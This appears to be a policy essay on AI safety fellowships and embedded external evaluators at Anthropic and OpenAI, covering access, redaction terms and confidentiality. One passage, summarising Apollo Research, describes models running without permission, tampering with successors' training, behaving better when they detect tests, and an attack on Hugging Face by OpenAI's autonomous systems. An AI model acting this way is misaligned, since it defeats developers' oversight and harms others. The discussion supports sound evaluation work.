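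Abdalla and Abdalla favour a stricter approach called sequestration, which means ending or sharply reducing ties between companies and researchers. In these programs, that would remove the mentors who can warn a fellow about duplicated effort. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject complete separation because academics would lose data they can't get elsewhere.

Dividing the roles would keep more of the benefit. A lab employee could advise the fellow while another organisation pays the stipend, a contract protects the fellow's right to publish, and someone other than the mentor handles any job application. MATS already comes close to this, and mainly lacks a public rule on what happens when a mentor's employer objects to a paper. This arrangement would still be a poor way to investigate a lab's conduct, which should be done by people the lab does not pay, supervise or expect to hire.

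## Who gains access, and to what

An access asymmetry is a difference in what two groups of researchers can see or use because of their ties to a lab. Fellowships and grants narrow this gap for the people who receive them but do little for the much larger number of applicants who are rejected. Even fellows see far less than a lab's own staff. Labs also learn more about applicants' plans than applicants learn about the labs' plans.

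### Admission, work permits and location

MATS admitted about 5.5% of its applicants for summer 2026. The acceptance rate was at most 7.5% for the Alignment Project, just under 2% for OpenAI's Superalignment grants and an estimated 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship. The Anthropic estimate comes from a forum post that cleverhack cites. The same post gives rates of around 3–10% for selective full-time programs and closer to 20% for part-time remote ones.

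Many people apply to several programs, so more of them get in somewhere than these rates suggest. But someone rejected by one program for lack of research experience will probably struggle to get into others too. Mentors' time is probably what limits admissions most. MATS has nearly one mentor for every fellow and could not admit many more people without giving each of them less supervision.

Anthropic does not require its fellows to have a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience, and has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. It does not appear to have published how many fellows lacked these credentials, or where those fellows came from.

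Anthropic's rules on work permits are stricter. It has told applicants that it is "not currently able to sponsor visas for fellows". Fellows need permission to work full-time in the US, the UK or Canada, and remote fellows must be in one of those countries, so an engineer in Nairobi can't take part from home.

Anthropic gave no reason for the rule. Work visas often tie a person to an employer, and fellows are not Anthropic's employees. A visa may also take longer to arrange than the fellowship's initial four months. But MATS, whose main program is even shorter, sponsors US J-1 exchange visitor visas, according to cleverhack. For someone without a work permit, MATS may be the most realistic way to get an Anthropic mentor. OpenAI left the eligibility rules for its Safety Fellowship to the application form.

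The Alignment Project can support researchers in more places because it pays them where they already work. Its applicants came from 42 countries, but its grants went to only eight. This is weak evidence of favouritism because, at the project's success rate, a country that sent two or three proposals would most likely have won nothing even if reviewers had chosen at random.

People who get into a program often end up in Berkeley or London. Five of the first six research programs on cleverhack's map have a base in one of those cities, and the sixth is in Cambridge, England. The nonprofit evaluator METR has disclosed that it works at Constellation alongside some lab staff and that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) treats these connections as a reason to doubt METR's independence.

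The same ties also help researchers coordinate. Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellows, METR's evaluators and lab employees can meet in one building and ask over lunch whether somebody has tried a particular experiment, while the engineer in Nairobi has to wait for a paper to find out. Online contact can make up for some of this, as Neel Nanda's five-week exploration phase for MATS candidates shows, but it depends on a mentor willing to spend the time.

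### Public products and internal systems

Fellows mostly use the same models as paying customers. Outside evaluators who work inside the labs get more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI made narrower agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research and Transluce, which study how AI models misbehave.

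| Group | Public models | Unreleased models | Internal tools, data or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Fellows | API credits | No | No |
| Anthropic Fellows | Open models and public APIs | Not by default | Not by default |
| Anthropic residents | Frontier models | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's Conceptual Reasoning fellows | Frontier Claude models | Not stated | Evaluation tools |
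| MATS fellows with lab-employed mentors | Yes | No general promise | No general promise |
| Alignment Project grantees | API and cloud credits | Not offered | Not offered |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Probably, as part of employee-like access | Tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Yes | Selected models, including versions saved during training | Selected training data, test results and monitoring systems |
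| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes | At least one | Selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

API credits are enough to study many safety questions, including whether models will resort to blackmail in a simulated company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three limits of testing only a model's final version, shortly before release.

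1. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. A misaligned model could start running without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught incidents like the one in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.
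2. Many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. An outsider can't tell from a model's answers whether the company monitors every internal use of it, or what staff do when they see something worrying.
3. A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Someone who sees only the final answer can easily miss this. Labs usually hide a model's full reasoning from customers, whereas Transluce's staff will be able to read it.

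Apollo wants to know whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to undermine their developers' control, and OpenAI is giving Apollo saved versions of models and records of how it intervened in training. Outsiders can watch a fault develop in an open model if its developers publish saved versions, but that won't show whether OpenAI's models have the same fault.

Outsiders can't repeat experiments that depend on a lab's training records, so duplicated effort is most likely on questions anyone can study with an API or an open model. A lab could reduce the overlap by putting more of its own staff on questions that require internal access and leaving more of the other questions to fellows and grantees. OpenAI's reasons for supporting the Alignment Project are similar. Lab researchers will still do some work on open models because it is often the quickest way to try an idea.

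### What applications tell a lab

The 2,700 proposals for OpenAI's Superalignment grants probably gave the best picture anyone had in early 2024 of what outside alignment researchers wanted to do. Reviewers could see which ideas were popular, who was pursuing them and what nobody had proposed. Applicants could learn about OpenAI's plans only from its list of questions and its published research.

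Other programs collect less information from applicants. Once accepted, Anthropic's fellows choose from mentors' ideas, so their applications probably reveal more about their abilities than about their plans. But some MATS streams ask for a full research proposal, and Anthropic's staff may have read applications to the government-run Alignment Project.

No lab appears to have published a rule on what its staff may do with ideas from rejected applications. OpenAI's announcement of its Safety Fellowship and Anthropic's call for fellows contain no such rule, though the application forms may. The Alignment Project's terms on sharing applicants' information with partners do not settle whether a partner could pursue an applicant's idea.

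Deliberate copying is probably rare, because a lab has plenty of ideas and would look bad if an applicant found out. An honest mix-up is more likely. A reviewer could read a proposal in February, forget where the idea came from and suggest it to a colleague in June. Or the lab might have started the same project long before the proposal arrived. The rejected applicant couldn't have known that and might suspect theft when the paper came out. In either case, an applicant who found money elsewhere would be duplicating the lab's work.

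Public research funders commonly bar reviewers from sharing or using what they read in applications. Labs could adopt the same rule, though it would be harder to follow at a company whose researchers work across much of the field. A dated internal list of projects would help settle disputes, since the lab could show an independent person that it had started first. Applicants can protect themselves by posting a short dated summary before they apply, which would also let other outsiders see what they are planning.

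In return for applicants' proposals, labs could publish how many they received on each topic. A language model could do most of the sorting, and the lab could merge small categories so that nobody could identify an applicant. Someone about to propose another study of a popular idea might then pick a different one. The counts would describe outsiders' plans rather than the lab's own, so a lab would have little commercial reason to keep them secret.

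### Evaluators who work inside the labs

Anthropic's case for admitting evaluators is that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the material would help malicious people, and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine this material and report their conclusions.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction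 was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

Earlier reviews had different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it. It did neither, but the three METR researchers had worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they had less confidential evidence to include.

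In a longer assessment that began in August 2026, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff and conducted some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the same assessment, states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and that METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR saw far more than in the earlier review, but readers had to take more of its reasoning on trust.

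A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the missing information could help other developers move faster, but acknowledged that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

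OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has only six weeks, and its staff needed OpenAI's approval. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the group can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The group will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can tell the public which access requests OpenAI refused.

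Conversations with employees are restricted too. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Huo that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Such conversations are the most likely way for a visitor to learn that an employee tried something last year. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not already approved.

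The evaluators had to bargain for these terms. According to a Reuters report relayed in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they were worried about trade secrets. A fellow who has just beaten 60 other applicants to a place probably won't threaten to walk away from such a negotiation, though an established organisation can.

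### What deeper access demands of the recipient

METR has published an outline of how it handles confidential material from labs. It sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted even within METR. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved can read an unreleased model's output or know what the model can do, when they will test it and which company made it. They call the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

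METR trains new employees individually, with a colleague playing someone who asks awkward questions. It keeps a log of slips and near-misses, and warns staff about meeting titles shown on screens outside rooms, walls that let sound through, and bets on public prediction markets. Staff also have to be careful about confirming that they don't have access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what they do have access to. A mentor who explains some refusals but not others gives away information in a similar way.

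METR also restricts the devices and software its staff use, monitors for suspicious logins and has outside experts review its security. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and spent a large amount of its credits. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that neither group got anything sensitive, but it increased its spending on security. A fellow working alone couldn't match these precautions, so a lab would have to provide a secure computer and perhaps a desk on site, as OpenAI is doing for Transluce.

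For coordination, METR's most important rule is that staff must not comment on labs based on non-public information. For example, they should avoid saying that no lab is close to managing a certain task. An evaluator at Constellation might know that Anthropic had abandoned an idea, yet be unable to warn a fellow a few desks away who was about to try it. Embedded evaluators can tell the public whether a lab's claims hold up, but under rules like these they can't tell others about its failed experiments.

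### Similar terms for fellows

Anthropic or OpenAI could offer fellows some of the same terms. Access to a lab's saved models and records would greatly help a fellow studying how a fault develops during training, but would be of little use to one comparing chatbots from several companies. The terms most worth copying are those that limit the lab. It has no veto, can redact only narrow categories of information, and cannot stop researchers from saying that something is missing. Transluce can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. Fellows would need a similar process even more, because their dispute may be with their own mentor.

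But internal access wouldn't make a fellow an independent evaluator. Anthropic wants evaluators to have no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its eleven weeks at Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. Anthropic's fellows could use internal data for research, but because they live on the company's stipend and often hope for a job there, their results wouldn't be an outside check on it.

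Fellows could also lose publications. If a lab applied Transluce's rule on internal-only models, a fellow might spend four months on an unreleased model and be able to publish only what they could reproduce on a released one. Even a paper published in full would be harder to check, because most outsiders couldn't repeat its tests without access to the model. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluations need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

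The harm to ordinary conversation might be even greater. A fellow who uses only public tools can usually describe their own experiments to anyone at Constellation. A fellow with internal access would have to remember before each conversation which facts came from a paper and which from a company document. That duty would probably continue after the fellowship ended. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also cover "cool off periods", and a similar rule for fellows could delay a move to a rival lab.

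For most fellows this would be a bad trade, so public tools are a sensible default. Labs could offer internal access for projects that require it, and show fellows the written terms before they choose. Those terms should let fellows tell other researchers that the lab has already worked on a topic, without giving the results. Otherwise, the fellows who know most about the lab's internal work may be unable to keep others from repeating it. The published terms for evaluators don't include this permission.
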